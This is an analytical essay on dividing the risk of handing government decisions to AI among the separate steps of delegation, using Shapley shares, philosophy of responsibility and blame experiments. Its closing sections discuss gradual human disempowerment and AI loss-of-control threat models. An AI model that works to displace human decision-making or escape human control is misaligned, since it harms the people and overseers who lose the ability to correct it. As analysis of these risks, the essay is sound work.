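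Knowing which step causes which does not settle the weights. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which uses such averages to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, describes two ways of using causal knowledge. Placing causes before their effects favours distant causes, while placing effects first favours immediate ones. Restricting the orders can also make the calculation easier. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) found cases in which ordinary Shapley shares are intractable but the restricted average can be computed in polynomial time. For causal graphs in general, they estimate the average by drawing feasible orders at random.

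In those models, putting causes first increases their share because an early feature also gets credit for the information it gives about later ones. At the agency, putting A first lowers its share because v(A) counts only the risk of A by itself and leaves out any later step that A makes more likely.

### Steps that make later steps likelier

Leaving step C aside, suppose there is a 20% chance that the agency will drop the sign-off (B) if officials still write the decisions, but a 60% chance if AI drafts them (A). Without A, the expected added risk is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. With A, it is (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 5) = 3.4 points. Step A therefore adds 3.0 points in expectation, three times its stand-alone effect.

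Of these 3.0 points, 1.4 would arise even if A had no influence on B (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3). The other 1.6 arise because A raises the chance of B by 40 percentage points, and B adds 4 points to an agency that already has A (0.4 × 4). A could also make B less likely. If a bad experience with AI drafts lowered the chance of B from 60% to 20%, A would add only 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 points, less than its stand-alone effect of 1 point.

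Assigning A's manager 3.0 points and B's manager the usual 4 would count some of the risk twice. Assigning each decision the change it makes to the *forecast* of risk avoids this. The forecast is 0.4 points before either decision, 3.4 after A and 5 after B, so A's share is 3.0 and B's is 1.6. They sum to 4.6, and the remaining 0.4 of the 5 points was in the forecast from the start. If the agency keeps the sign-off instead, the forecast falls from 3.4 to 1, and that decision gets a credit of 2.4. The intermediate forecasts cancel as before. However, the shares now depend on probabilities that nobody can check directly.

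One objection is that someone else decides whether to take step B. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law article on slippery slopes, calls this the automaton objection, which holds that people can take a good early step and refuse a bad later one. On this view, A's manager should answer for at most 1.4 points, and whoever drops the sign-off should answer for the disputed 1.6.

But an early step can change a later choice while leaving it free. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) discusses first steps that lower the cost of the next. Once AI drafts are in the agency's computer system, dropping the sign-off may take little more than a change of settings, so a reasonable manager who would once have refused might agree. A manager deciding on A should therefore count all 3.0 points, because they are a forecast of what will happen, whoever is to blame. The objection is stronger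 afterwards, when B's manager has made a free and informed choice.

Some evidence suggests that people who delegate to AI go on to delegate more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic found new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom. This is consistent with early steps encouraging later ones, but it does not isolate that effect, because people who distrust the agent may stop using it and the product also improved over time.

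### Tracing a single run of AI agents

The risk table assumes that the final risk depends only on which steps the agency has taken, not on their order, but this may not hold. If the agency dissolved its staff before AI began drafting, there might be nobody left to write down how the old procedure worked, and the final risk could be higher than 12 points. The set of all three steps would then have no single value, so we could not use the usual Shapley calculation. We could still calculate chronological shares, since they need only the risks along the path the agency took.

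In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (July 2026), Jiang, Zhu and Zhu address this problem for teams of AI agents that pass messages to one another. They want to know how much each agent contributed to the team's answer. The same subset of agents can have different effects under different workflows, because an agent's contribution depends on where its text appears and which agent uses it next. Removing an agent and rerunning the task also changes what every later agent reads, and therefore how it responds.

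Their method therefore analyses the record of a single run. It starts from the points that the answer earned under a scoring guide. A language model traces the information behind each point back through the messages to find which groups of agents were enough to support it. The method then deletes redundant groups, writes the rest as interaction terms and divides each term equally among its members. The resulting shares are Shapley shares of a value function inferred from that one run.

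In one medical example, a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points. Either agents 1 and 2 together or agent 3 alone could support it. The interaction terms are 10 for the pair, 10 for agent 3 and, because the two routes overlap, −10 for all three. Each term is split equally among its agents, so agents 1 and 2 get 5 − 3.33 = 1.67 points each, and agent 3 gets 10 − 3.33 = 6.67.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method against an exhaustive calculation that scored every subset of three agents on 50 medical questions. The two rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.814, where 1 means perfect agreement, and the new method used 85.7% fewer calls to language models. Removing one agent at a time gave a correlation of only 0.575. With four agents, the new method's correlation fell to 0.665.

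For the test that produced these figures, the researchers built a workflow in which the agents worked independently, because the exhaustive calculation makes sense only if order has no effect. The test shows that the method roughly recovers ordinary Shapley shares where those exist, but it cannot show that the shares are right in workflows where order matters, which the method was designed for.

Jiang and colleagues compared these shares with the damage done when an agent fails. They inserted false information into one agent's work at a time, in four workflows with 50 cases each. With moderate or strong errors, the ranking of agents by share had an average correlation of 0.868 with the ranking by lost score. For some agents near the end of a workflow, the damage was out of proportion to their share. In the medical-safety workflow, the agent that chose the next action had 22% of the total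 contribution, but removing it accounted for 78% of the losses from removing agents one at a time. In a separate test, an agent that only merged and formatted the others' work had a very low share because it added little information of its own. Corrupting it could still ruin the whole answer, since everything the other agents had produced passed through it.

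## The case against dividing risk at all

The first agency's 12 points of risk divide into 3, 6 and 3 by Shapley share, 4 each by equal share, and 1, 4 and 7 if the agency took the steps in the order A, B, C. Some critics think these divisions measure nothing, because interacting causes have no separate amounts to measure. Others object to treating responsibility as a fixed total, in which one person's share shrinks as another's grows. The two objections are independent, since a court could believe that each step caused a definite amount of risk and still hold two managers fully responsible for the same loss.

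### Contributing and making a difference

In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, Sober (2010) starts with a question that physics can answer, whether gravity or electricity accounts for more of a particle's acceleration. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical one. Suppose the forces push the same way, and gravity alone would produce an acceleration of 3 units and electricity alone 5. Together they produce 8 units, of which gravity contributes 3. Gravity also makes a difference of 3 units, since the acceleration would be 5 without it. Sober distinguishes how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made, but for forces the two are equal because forces add.

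The first question has no answer when it is asked about the roles of genes and environment in one person's height. Nobody grows without genes or without an environment, so there can be no law for how many centimetres each produces alone. The second question has many answers, because the difference diet made depends on the person's genes and on the diet used for comparison. A better childhood diet might have made one woman 6 cm taller, while a woman with different genes might have gained only 2 cm from the same diet.

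Sober was building on the work of the geneticist Richard Lewontin. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 article, compares two ways for two men to build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

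Of the agency's risk, the 1 point from AI drafting alone and the 2 points from dropping the sign-off alone each belong to a single step. The other nine points need two or three steps together and belong to no single step. No further facts would show how many of the 4 points that need both B and C came from dropping the sign-off and how many from dissolving the staff. Step C adds 0, 0, 4 or 7 points, depending on which other steps are in place. The Shapley share averages these differences without uncovering any single contribution underlying them.

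Geneticists and philosophers of biology broadly accept this point about individuals. Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, says it would make no sense to credit 50 kg of a 70 kg person's weight to genes and the other 20 kg to environment. Researchers still dispute whether they can divide the *variation* in a trait across a population.

For delegation, we could likewise compare many agencies, instead of dividing one agency's risk, and ask which step accounts for most of the differences between them. Lewontin's objection is that the answer depends on the mix of cases in the population. Suppose many agencies have the first agency's table of risks and have all taken step A. In one country, half of them have taken B and, independently, half have taken C. In another, 90% have taken B.

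| Source of the variance in risk | Half have taken B | 90% have taken B |
|---|---|---|
| Step B | 70% | 31% |
| Step C | 15% | 62% |
| Interaction of B and C | 15% | 7% |

The steps have the same effects in both countries. If every agency had dropped the sign-off, step B would explain none of the variance, although bringing the sign-off back would still reduce risk more than undoing any other single step.

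Egeland replies that such figures can still be informative. If some of the variation in a trait is associated with genetic variation, that is evidence that genes affect the trait, provided that genes and environments are not strongly correlated and do not interact strongly. By the same reasoning, variance across agencies could be evidence that a step matters. But it could not supply shares for steps like B and C, whose shares are disputed because the steps interact strongly.

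### Causes of disease that sum to more than 100%

In public health, Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, criticises researchers who force the causes of disease to sum to 100%. Her examples include phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body cannot process phenylalanine, a substance in food. The intellectual disability it can cause requires both the faulty gene and a diet containing phenylalanine. Removing either cause would prevent every case, so the disability is 100% genetic and 100% environmental. The Shapley rule would assign 50% to each cause.

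In 1981 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States. It attributed 30% of the deaths to tobacco and 35% to diet, and its best estimates summed to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that causes of cancer interact and warned readers not to add the figures, but according to Krieger, scientists and journalists did so anyway. When Peto published nearly the same table in 1985, he added a line for the total, which read "200 or more". He explained that one cancer may have several causes, and that the known figures added up to about 100 only by coincidence.

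A related mistake is to treat the share of variation that a factor explains as the share of cases it causes. In 2015 an article in *Science* attributed about two-thirds of cancer to chance, because the number of stem-cell divisions in a tissue explained 65% of the variation in cancer risk between tissues. Krieger quotes a reply by Weinberg and Zaykin, who imagined a new poison that doubles the rate of every cancer. Half of all cases would then be due to the poison, but cell divisions would still explain the same share of the variation, because the risk in every tissue would have doubled.

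Krieger instead recommends estimating what a particular change would achieve. One study estimated that a $15 minimum wage in New York City would have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths. The researchers did not have to divide those deaths among poor diet, stress and bad housing.

Krieger goes too far in saying that the contributions of several causes *must* sum to more than 100%. That is true of complements, such as the gene and the diet, but not of substitutes, such as the second agency's two handovers. Her criticism also targets people who mistake a share for the amount of harm they could prevent, so it has less force against someone who openly uses shares as a rule for dividing a bill.

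### Full responsibility for more than one person

The other objection would stand even if we could measure how much each cause contributed. In 1985 the philosopher Michael Zimmerman attacked the idea that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for an outcome, so that each person's share shrinks as more people take part. Another philosopher, Alex Kaiserman, calls this idea the "pie fallacy". He holds that a person's degree of responsibility depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them, so how responsible anyone else is does not matter in itself.

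Kaiserman compares three cases. In One Assassin, a gunman shoots and kills a victim. In Two Assassins, a second gunman also fires, both bullets strike at once, and either alone would have killed the victim. In Hardy Victim, both gunmen fire, but the victim is unusually tough and only the two bullets together are enough to kill.

Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree that the first gunman is as responsible in Two Assassins as in One Assassin. His shot was still enough to kill, and the second gunman's arrival did not weaken the link between that shot and the death. Each gunman is fully but not solely responsible. If there were a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, the first gunman's responsibility would have to fall. Parfit's principle that an act harms only if it makes a difference, by contrast, implies that neither shot by itself harms the victim.

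They disagree about Hardy Victim. Zimmerman thinks the first gunman is still fully responsible. Every shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as a clear line of fire and a victim without a bulletproof vest, and he sees no reason why it should matter that one of these conditions is another person's shot. Kaiserman replies that the second shot is a cause of the death, whereas the missing vest is only part of the background. He concludes that the first gunman's shot contributed to causing the death without being enough to cause it, so the first gunman is less responsible than in the other two cases.

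This reduction does not mean that the second gunman has taken some of the first gunman's responsibility. If the second gun had instead fallen off a shelf and gone off by itself, the first gunman's shot would have contributed just as much, and Kaiserman would judge him just as responsible, although nobody would be responsible for the rest. Kaiserman makes the same point about a bomb whose fuse goes out before the explosion. The person who planted it seems less responsible for the resulting death whether a passer-by or lightning relights the fuse.

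At the second agency, the managers who approved D and E are like the two assassins. If the hidden fault does its damage, each will have approved a handover that was enough to cause the harm, so on both philosophers' views neither manager's responsibility is reduced by the other's approval. The 4 points of risk that need both B and C resemble Hardy Victim. If that harm occurred, Zimmerman's reasoning would make the managers who approved B and C both fully responsible, while Kaiserman's would make each partly responsible.

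Kaiserman's position depends on distinguishing causes from background conditions, and he accepts that people do this partly by what they consider normal. That is a weakness when norms are changing. While most agencies still require an official's sign-off, dropping it looks like a cause of whatever follows. Once most have dropped it, its absence may look like background, and the manager who dissolves the trained staff may seem to have caused the harm alone. Zimmerman's view avoids this instability, but it treats a gunman whose bullet was enough to kill exactly like one whose bullet was not.

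### Counting the changes that would make an act decisive

Responsibility can come in degrees without adding up to a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. An act that was already decisive has N = 0 and a degree of 1. An act that did not cause the outcome at all has a degree of 0.

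In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters is decisive and has a degree of 1, so their degrees sum to 6. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one voter became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6 and the eleven degrees sum to about 1.8.

The measure can be compared with the others by applying them all to the first gunman.

| | One Assassin | Two Assassins | Hardy Victim |
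|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/(N + 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Zimmerman | full | full | full |
| Kaiserman | full | full | partial |

The Shapley rule divides one death equally between the two gunmen in both of the last two cases. Chockler and Halpern's measure lowers responsibility only where the death would have happened anyway, which is the opposite of Kaiserman's view. Kaiserman accuses them of the pie fallacy and notes that they admit responsibility seems more diffuse when a motion passes 100–99 than when it passes 1–0, although their measure gives every winning voter a degree of 1 in both. The accusation is only partly fair, because the measure has no fixed total to distribute, but it does halve the first gunman's responsibility simply because someone else fired too.

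Suppose each interaction term at the first agency is the chance of a separate way for the harm to happen. Every step involved in each of these ways is decisive, so averaging the degrees of responsibility over all of them gives 6, 11 and 7 points, the same as the removal effects. At the second agency, each handover has a degree of 1/2, which gives 5 points each, the same as the Shapley shares. The measure therefore assigns some blame to both managers at the second agency, and it does not halve the blame when two steps were both necessary.

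Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect given what he knows, or ought to know, before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither measure includes intentions or the person's other options, so neither settles whether an act was wrong. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) also considers a definition of causation that takes account of what is normal, which would bring in some of the same judgements Kaiserman relies on.

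### How people assign blame

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary judgements follow this measure. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) used team tasks in which the measure's predictions differ from those of splitting a fixed amount of blame equally among those who failed. In the first experiment, 83 students in Jerusalem read about four chefs on a cooking show. The team needed the main dish, the dessert and at least one of the two starters to succeed, so the two starter chefs were substitutes for each other, and each was a complement to the main-dish and dessert chefs.

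In the second experiment, 61 psychology students in London used a scale from 0 to 10 to judge players of a computer game with the same structure. The table shows how much they blamed a player in the position of a starter chef who had failed.

| Who else failed | Equal division of one unit | 1/(N + 1) | Average blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three others | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| Both complements, but not the substitute | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3.69 |
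| The substitute and one complement | 1/3 | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| The substitute only | 1/2 | 1 | 6.95 |

If people were dividing a fixed amount, the player's blame should have risen whenever one of the others succeeded. Instead it fell sharply when the substitute succeeded, as Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts. Blame rose clearly when both complements succeeded, which made the player decisive. The measure also predicts a rise when only one complement succeeded, but the small increase from 5.75 to 6.00 could easily have been chance, and there was no rise in the chefs experiment.

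Participants also departed from the measure when all four members failed. They blamed the two whose success was indispensable more than the two substitutes, although the measure gave all four a degree of 1/3. Zultan and colleagues suggested that people count the ways someone could have become decisive. A starter chef has one route, which requires both the main dish and the dessert to succeed. The dessert chef has two, because the main dish must succeed but either starter will do. Their revised formula replaces N with 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …), where each n is the number of changes along one route. With two routes of two changes each, the dessert chef's N falls from 2 to 1 and the degree rises to 1/2.

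They tested the revision on 40 people in the United States, using a team that needed player D to succeed along with either C alone or both A and B. When everyone failed, the original measure gave C and D the same degree, 1/2, while the revised one gave D 0.6. Participants blamed D more than C, with ratings of 19.25 and 15.35 on a scale of 0 to 20. But they blamed C less when B succeeded than when everyone failed, which neither version predicted.

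A later experiment in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) found a larger problem. Forty people judged how critical a player was to a team before anyone acted, and then how responsible the player was for the result. In one comparison, all four members of a team failed. If one success would have been enough to win, each player was decisive and had a degree of responsibility of 1. If all four had to succeed, each had a degree of only 1/4. Participants nevertheless held the player more responsible when all four had to succeed.

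This result bears on the dispute over the assassins. When a team needs everyone to succeed, one failure is enough for defeat, just as one bullet was enough to kill in Two Assassins. When one success is enough, the team loses only if everyone fails, just as the death in Hardy Victim required both bullets. Participants' judgements were therefore closer to Kaiserman's view than to Chockler and Halpern's measure. But participants also held people more responsible when they were closer to being decisive. When Lagnado and colleagues kept the team's structure the same, average responsibility rose from 48 to 58 to 82 out of 100 as the number of changes needed to make a person decisive fell from two to one to none. Across 36 situations, Chockler and Halpern's measure alone had a correlation of 0.77 with people's judgements, and combining it with criticality raised the correlation to 0.90.

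Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people do not simply divide a fixed sum of responsibility. Their evidence supports this for the questions they asked, in which participants rated each player or situation on a separate scale. People might answer differently if they had to distribute 100 points of blame, as a court in effect does when it divides damages. Even widespread agreement about blame in team games would not show that Zimmerman is right about what responsibility is.

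### Reporting combinations instead of shares

Critics of shares can still offer a decision-maker numbers. Lewontin thought that geneticists should study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait produced by each combination of genotype and environment. The agency's table of risks is the same kind of table. A report based on it could state that the three steps together add 12 points of risk, and that this would fall to 6 if the agency stopped AI drafting, to 1 if it restored the sign-off, or to 5 if it rebuilt its trained staff. It could add that 3 of the 12 points come from single steps, 6 from interactions between two steps, and 3 from the interaction of all three.

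That last sentence uses the interaction terms, which are shorter to report than a large table but easier to misread, because their values depend on where the count begins. The term for A and C is zero when counting up from no delegation. It is −3 when counting down from full delegation, because undoing A lowers the risk by 6 points and undoing C lowers it by 7, but undoing both lowers it by only 10. Both values are correct and come from the same table. Someone told only that A and C do not interact might expect undoing both to lower the risk by 13 points.

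The full table avoids this problem, but twenty steps would require more than a million entries. If only single steps and pairs matter, 210 terms are enough, although an agency would need evidence that larger combinations add nothing. Lewontin acknowledged that even simple norms of reaction are hard to obtain. In the fruit fly data he reproduced, the genotypes that survived best at one temperature often did worse at another. Researchers can breed flies with the same genes and raise them at different temperatures, but nobody can raise the same person or run the same agency twice. In practice, a report would have to cover the present situation and the few alternatives the agency is seriously considering, with a range for each estimate.

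### Bills that have to be divided

A court sometimes has to do more than present a table. Suppose the harm occurs, the loss is $12 million, and three departments each took one of the first agency's steps. Charging each department for its removal effect would collect twice the loss, and charging each the full amount, on the ground that each was fully responsible, would collect three times the loss. The court therefore has to decide how much each department pays.

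Kaiserman's argument allows for this because he separates responsibility from liability. He notes the common assumption that what one person owes in compensation depends on how responsible others are, since the payments must add up to the loss. He has disputed that assumption elsewhere, but his case against the pie fallacy does not depend on rejecting it. Two people can each be fully responsible for an injury and each owe half the compensation, just as two people who co-sign a loan can each be answerable for all of it even though the bank can collect it only once.

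A rule for dividing the bill can also be useful even if it isn't based on a fact about causes. Friends who split a restaurant bill equally do so because the rule is quick and they can agree on it in advance, not because they believe they all ate the same amount. The Shapley rule's equal division of interactions could be justified in a similar way, and so could a rule that charges more to whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. But the justification would have to come from fairness or from the rule's effects on behaviour. If the court replaced Shapley shares with equal shares, the department that dissolved the staff would pay $4 million instead of $3 million, and the one that dropped the sign-off would pay $4 million instead of $6 million, but the table of risks would not change.

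## What counts as a step, and compared with what

All the rules for dividing the risk start from the same table, which depends on two choices. One is to count what the first agency did as three steps, rather than two or four. The other is to measure the added risk against the agency as it was before any handover. Different choices can move points from one step to another even if nothing at the agency changes.

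### Splitting and merging

Step B, dropping the official sign-off, is one entry on the list. Suppose dropping it takes two approvals, one from the legal department and one from the head of operations, and neither has any effect without the other. If each approval is listed as a separate step, the list has four steps instead of three. Each interaction term that included B now includes both approvals, so the Shapley rule divides it among one more step.

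| Interaction term | Size | To A | To each half of B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | | |
| B | 2 | | 1 | |
| A and B | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | |
| B and C | 4 | | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 12 | 2.42 | 3.75 | 2.08 |

B's Shapley total rises from 6 points to 7.5, although the agency has done the same thing as before. A's equal share falls from 4 points to 3. The removal effects of A and C stay at 6 and 7, because undoing either step leads to the same situation however many approvals B took. If B took ten approvals, all necessary, its Shapley total would be 9.95. As the number of approvals grows, B's total approaches its removal effect of 11, while the Shapley shares of A and C shrink towards their stand-alone effects of 1 and 0.

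*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies the same effect in markets that pay people for data used to train AI. Two providers whose data is worth 1 together and nothing apart have Shapley shares of 1/2 each. If the first provider submits its data under two names, and all the data is still necessary, each of the three names gets 1/3, so the first provider collects 2/3. When n participants are all necessary and one of them splits into k necessary parts, that participant's share grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). For the 4 points that need both B and C, n and k are both 2, so B's share grows by a factor of 4/3, from 2 points to 2.67.

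Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every name on the list its exact Shapley share and also ensure that nobody gains by splitting. People want small shares of a risk, so they are tempted to merge their steps instead. The manager of B would prefer to record the two approvals as one step, and the manager of A would prefer to list them separately.

Splitting can also lower a share. If either approval were enough to end the sign-off, B's total would fall to 4.5 points, and A and C would get 3.58 and 3.92. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) shows that in voting bodies whose members have unequal numbers of votes, a member who divides its votes between two identities may likewise gain or lose. The two approvals would also be substitutes, like the second agency's handovers, so each would have a removal effect of zero.

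### Weights and owners

One reply is to give each half of B half the weight of a full step. Every interaction term then divides as before, and the shares return to 3 for A, 3 for each half of B and 3 for C. But assigning those weights already assumes that the two approvals make up one step.

Steps can also be grouped by owner, and a reviewer can check who owns each step. Owen extended the Shapley share in 1977 to players who belong to separate unions, as *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) recounts. The rule first divides each interaction term equally among the owners whose steps it requires, then divides each owner's part equally among that owner's steps. If one department gives both approvals, B's total is 6 points again.

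Ownership can change without affecting the risk, though. Suppose the department responsible for the sign-off also takes charge of the reserve staff, so that steps B and C have the same owner. A's share then rises from 3 points to 3.5, while B gets 5.75 and C gets 2.75. The manager who let AI draft decisions now answers for more risk because the organisation chart changed.

Burnat and Davidson instead group data by evidence of copying and calculate shares for the groups. In their tests on artificial data, providers who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates under several names earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley rule and 0.96 times with grouping. But a provider who divides its data into separate parts leaves no such evidence, because the parts do not resemble each other. Likewise, the agency's legal opinion and operational order look like different decisions, and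 only someone who knows the procedure can see that neither works alone.

B's total Banzhaf value stays at 5.75 points if B is split into two necessary approvals, but falls to 4.31 if it is split into three. Both splits reduce the values of A and C.

For someone deciding what to do, the natural unit is whatever that person can do or undo at one time. An official who can restore the sign-off by withdrawing one approval needs only the 11-point figure. A rule for dividing the total has no equally natural unit, but grouping steps by the department that owns them is probably the best substitute where the departments are stable.

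### Three baselines

AI companies often report the "marginal risk" of a new model, meaning the risk with the model minus the risk in some comparison case. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe four comparisons: people doing the same task, the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for using these baselines inconsistently.

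The choice matters just as much for delegation. The table below gives the agency's Shapley shares under three baselines.

| Baseline | Total added risk | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency before any handover | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| The same work done by overloaded people | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| An agency where B happens anyway | 10 | 4.5 | – | 5.5 |

The first row is for the case where people would go on doing the work as well as they do now. The second is for a case where applications are increasing and overloaded officials would start signing decisions unread, adding 4 points of risk even without AI. In this case, either A or B would free enough of the officials' time to prevent that. The three steps together then add only 12 − 4 = 8 points compared with leaving the work to people, and AI drafting alone would lower the risk by 3 points instead of raising it by 1. Dissolving the trained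 staff saves no time, so C gets no credit for preventing the extra risk, and its share is now three times A's.

An agency may not know how well its own people perform. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for deciding whether AI should replace an existing process, compares the AI with that process instead of estimating the absolute risk of each. Its reason is that the correct outcomes are often unknown or arrive late, especially for old processes that everyone assumes are safe. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* uses a person without an AI adviser as the baseline, and measures loss of control against what that person could have achieved, judged by their original aims. Its index credits benevolent advice, so a good adviser can offset some of the loss.

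In the third row, a ministry will end the sign-off at every agency, whatever this one does. The 2 points that B adds alone become part of the background, and A and C divide the other 10, including the points that also need B. C's stand-alone effect rises from 0 to 4. The removal effects of A and C are 6 and 7 under all three baselines, because each is measured with the other steps already in place.

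Taking other people's delegation as given is reasonable when one can't control it, but more troubling when everyone does it. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI, and at least six of these referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. Relaxing them could not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards had to stay stronger than the competitor's.

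That reasoning works if the models are perfect substitutes, like the second agency's two handovers, but Williams and colleagues doubt that they are. Harmful medical advice, for instance, would reach more people if a second company relaxed its safeguards, and criminals might combine two models with different strengths. Even with perfect substitutes, each company can excuse itself by pointing to the others. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker.

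In a forum discussion titled *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argued that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. A reply gave an example with three independent developers in which the third adds 2.88 percentage points to a total risk of 89.28%, making its marginal risk about 31 times smaller than the total. If the developers are alike, each one's Shapley share is 29.76 points.

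A baseline can also move as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if each new model is compared only with the riskiest models already available, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. At the first agency, a limit of 7 points per step would allow A, B and C in turn, since they add 1, 4 and 7, even if the agency would never accept all 12 points at once. The increments still sum to 12, so the moving baseline does no harm if someone keeps a running total, but developers may not have the figures to do so. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and other companies' models.

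### How many scenarios, and how reliable

Once the steps and the baseline are settled, an analyst has to estimate the risk for every combination of steps taken and not taken. Three steps give 8 combinations, ten give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. An agency that takes its steps one at a time passes through only 4, 11 or 21 of these, so half the estimates for three steps, and nearly all of them for ten or twenty, are for combinations that never occurred.

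Using more uncertain inputs does not by itself make the Shapley share less reliable. Suppose the estimates for the seven non-empty scenarios have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. A Shapley share gives three of the scenarios a weight of 1/3 and the other four a weight of 1/6, some positive and some negative, so its error is √(3/9 + 4/36) = 0.67 points. A removal effect is the difference between two full estimates, so its error is √2 = 1.41 points. The Shapley share has the smaller error because averaging lets the errors partly cancel. Relative to the figures themselves, though, the errors are similar, at 22% of C's Shapley share of 3 points and 20% of its removal effect of 7 points.

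The assumption of equal errors also favours the Shapley share. If the agency took A, then B, then C, it has some experience of A alone, of A and B, and of all three steps together, but none of the other four combinations. If the estimates for those four are three times as uncertain, the error of C's Shapley share rises to 1.41 points. The error of C's removal effect stays at 1.41 points because it uses only combinations the agency has experienced. If the four estimates are more uncertain than that, C's removal effect is more reliable than its Shapley share. Only the latest step has this advantage. A's removal effect requires an estimate for B and C without A, which the agency has never experienced, and its error would be 3.16 points if that estimate were three times as uncertain.

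Errors in the same direction affect the two measures differently. If the experts overstate every scenario except the starting one by 3 points, each Shapley share is 1 point too high, but the removal effects do not change.

Modellers can reduce the number of inputs by assuming that most interactions are absent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that a model with five parameters has 10 pairs of them and one with ten has 45. Most current models avoid estimating these interactions by treating the parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. At the first agency, treating the steps as independent would give a total of 2.98 points, and including pairwise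 interactions but not the three-way term would give 9.

Nobody can test such models against the catastrophes they describe, because those have not happened. Jackson and colleagues discuss partly checking a model by seeing whether the Shapley ranking of its variables stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. A stable ranking shows that the model is coherent, but it may still be inaccurate. The agency's ranking would easily fail this check, since a small error in one estimate is enough to break the tie between A and C.

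### Whether gradual disempowerment has steps

An agency can list its own handovers because someone approved each one. A whole society's loss of influence, as Kulveit and colleagues described it, may not divide into steps at all. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests that "thousands or millions" of reasonable delegations could leave no human really deciding anything. With even a thousand steps, the number of combinations to compare has 302 digits.

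Deciding which steps belong on the list is also hard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and repeats an earlier call to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. An entry that says only "AI drafts decisions" doesn't distinguish an official who rewrites most of the drafts, and may simply have a new tool, from one who signs them unread and has handed over a decision.

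The most detailed numbers so far are for misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the expected damage from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the cost of a successful attack. It then estimates how much AI raises these factors above a baseline without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general approach of identifying credible accident scenarios and assigning a probability to each step.

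Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that this approach fails for loss of control, because nobody has an established way to break it into quantifiable steps and no past catastrophes exist from which to estimate a rate. Fault trees, which trace an accident back to failed parts, assume a clear triggering event that a gradual loss of control may lack. Carlucci and colleagues turned to qualitative methods, but expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same sources. Two careful reviewers could therefore list different steps, and so assign different shares, for the same organisation.

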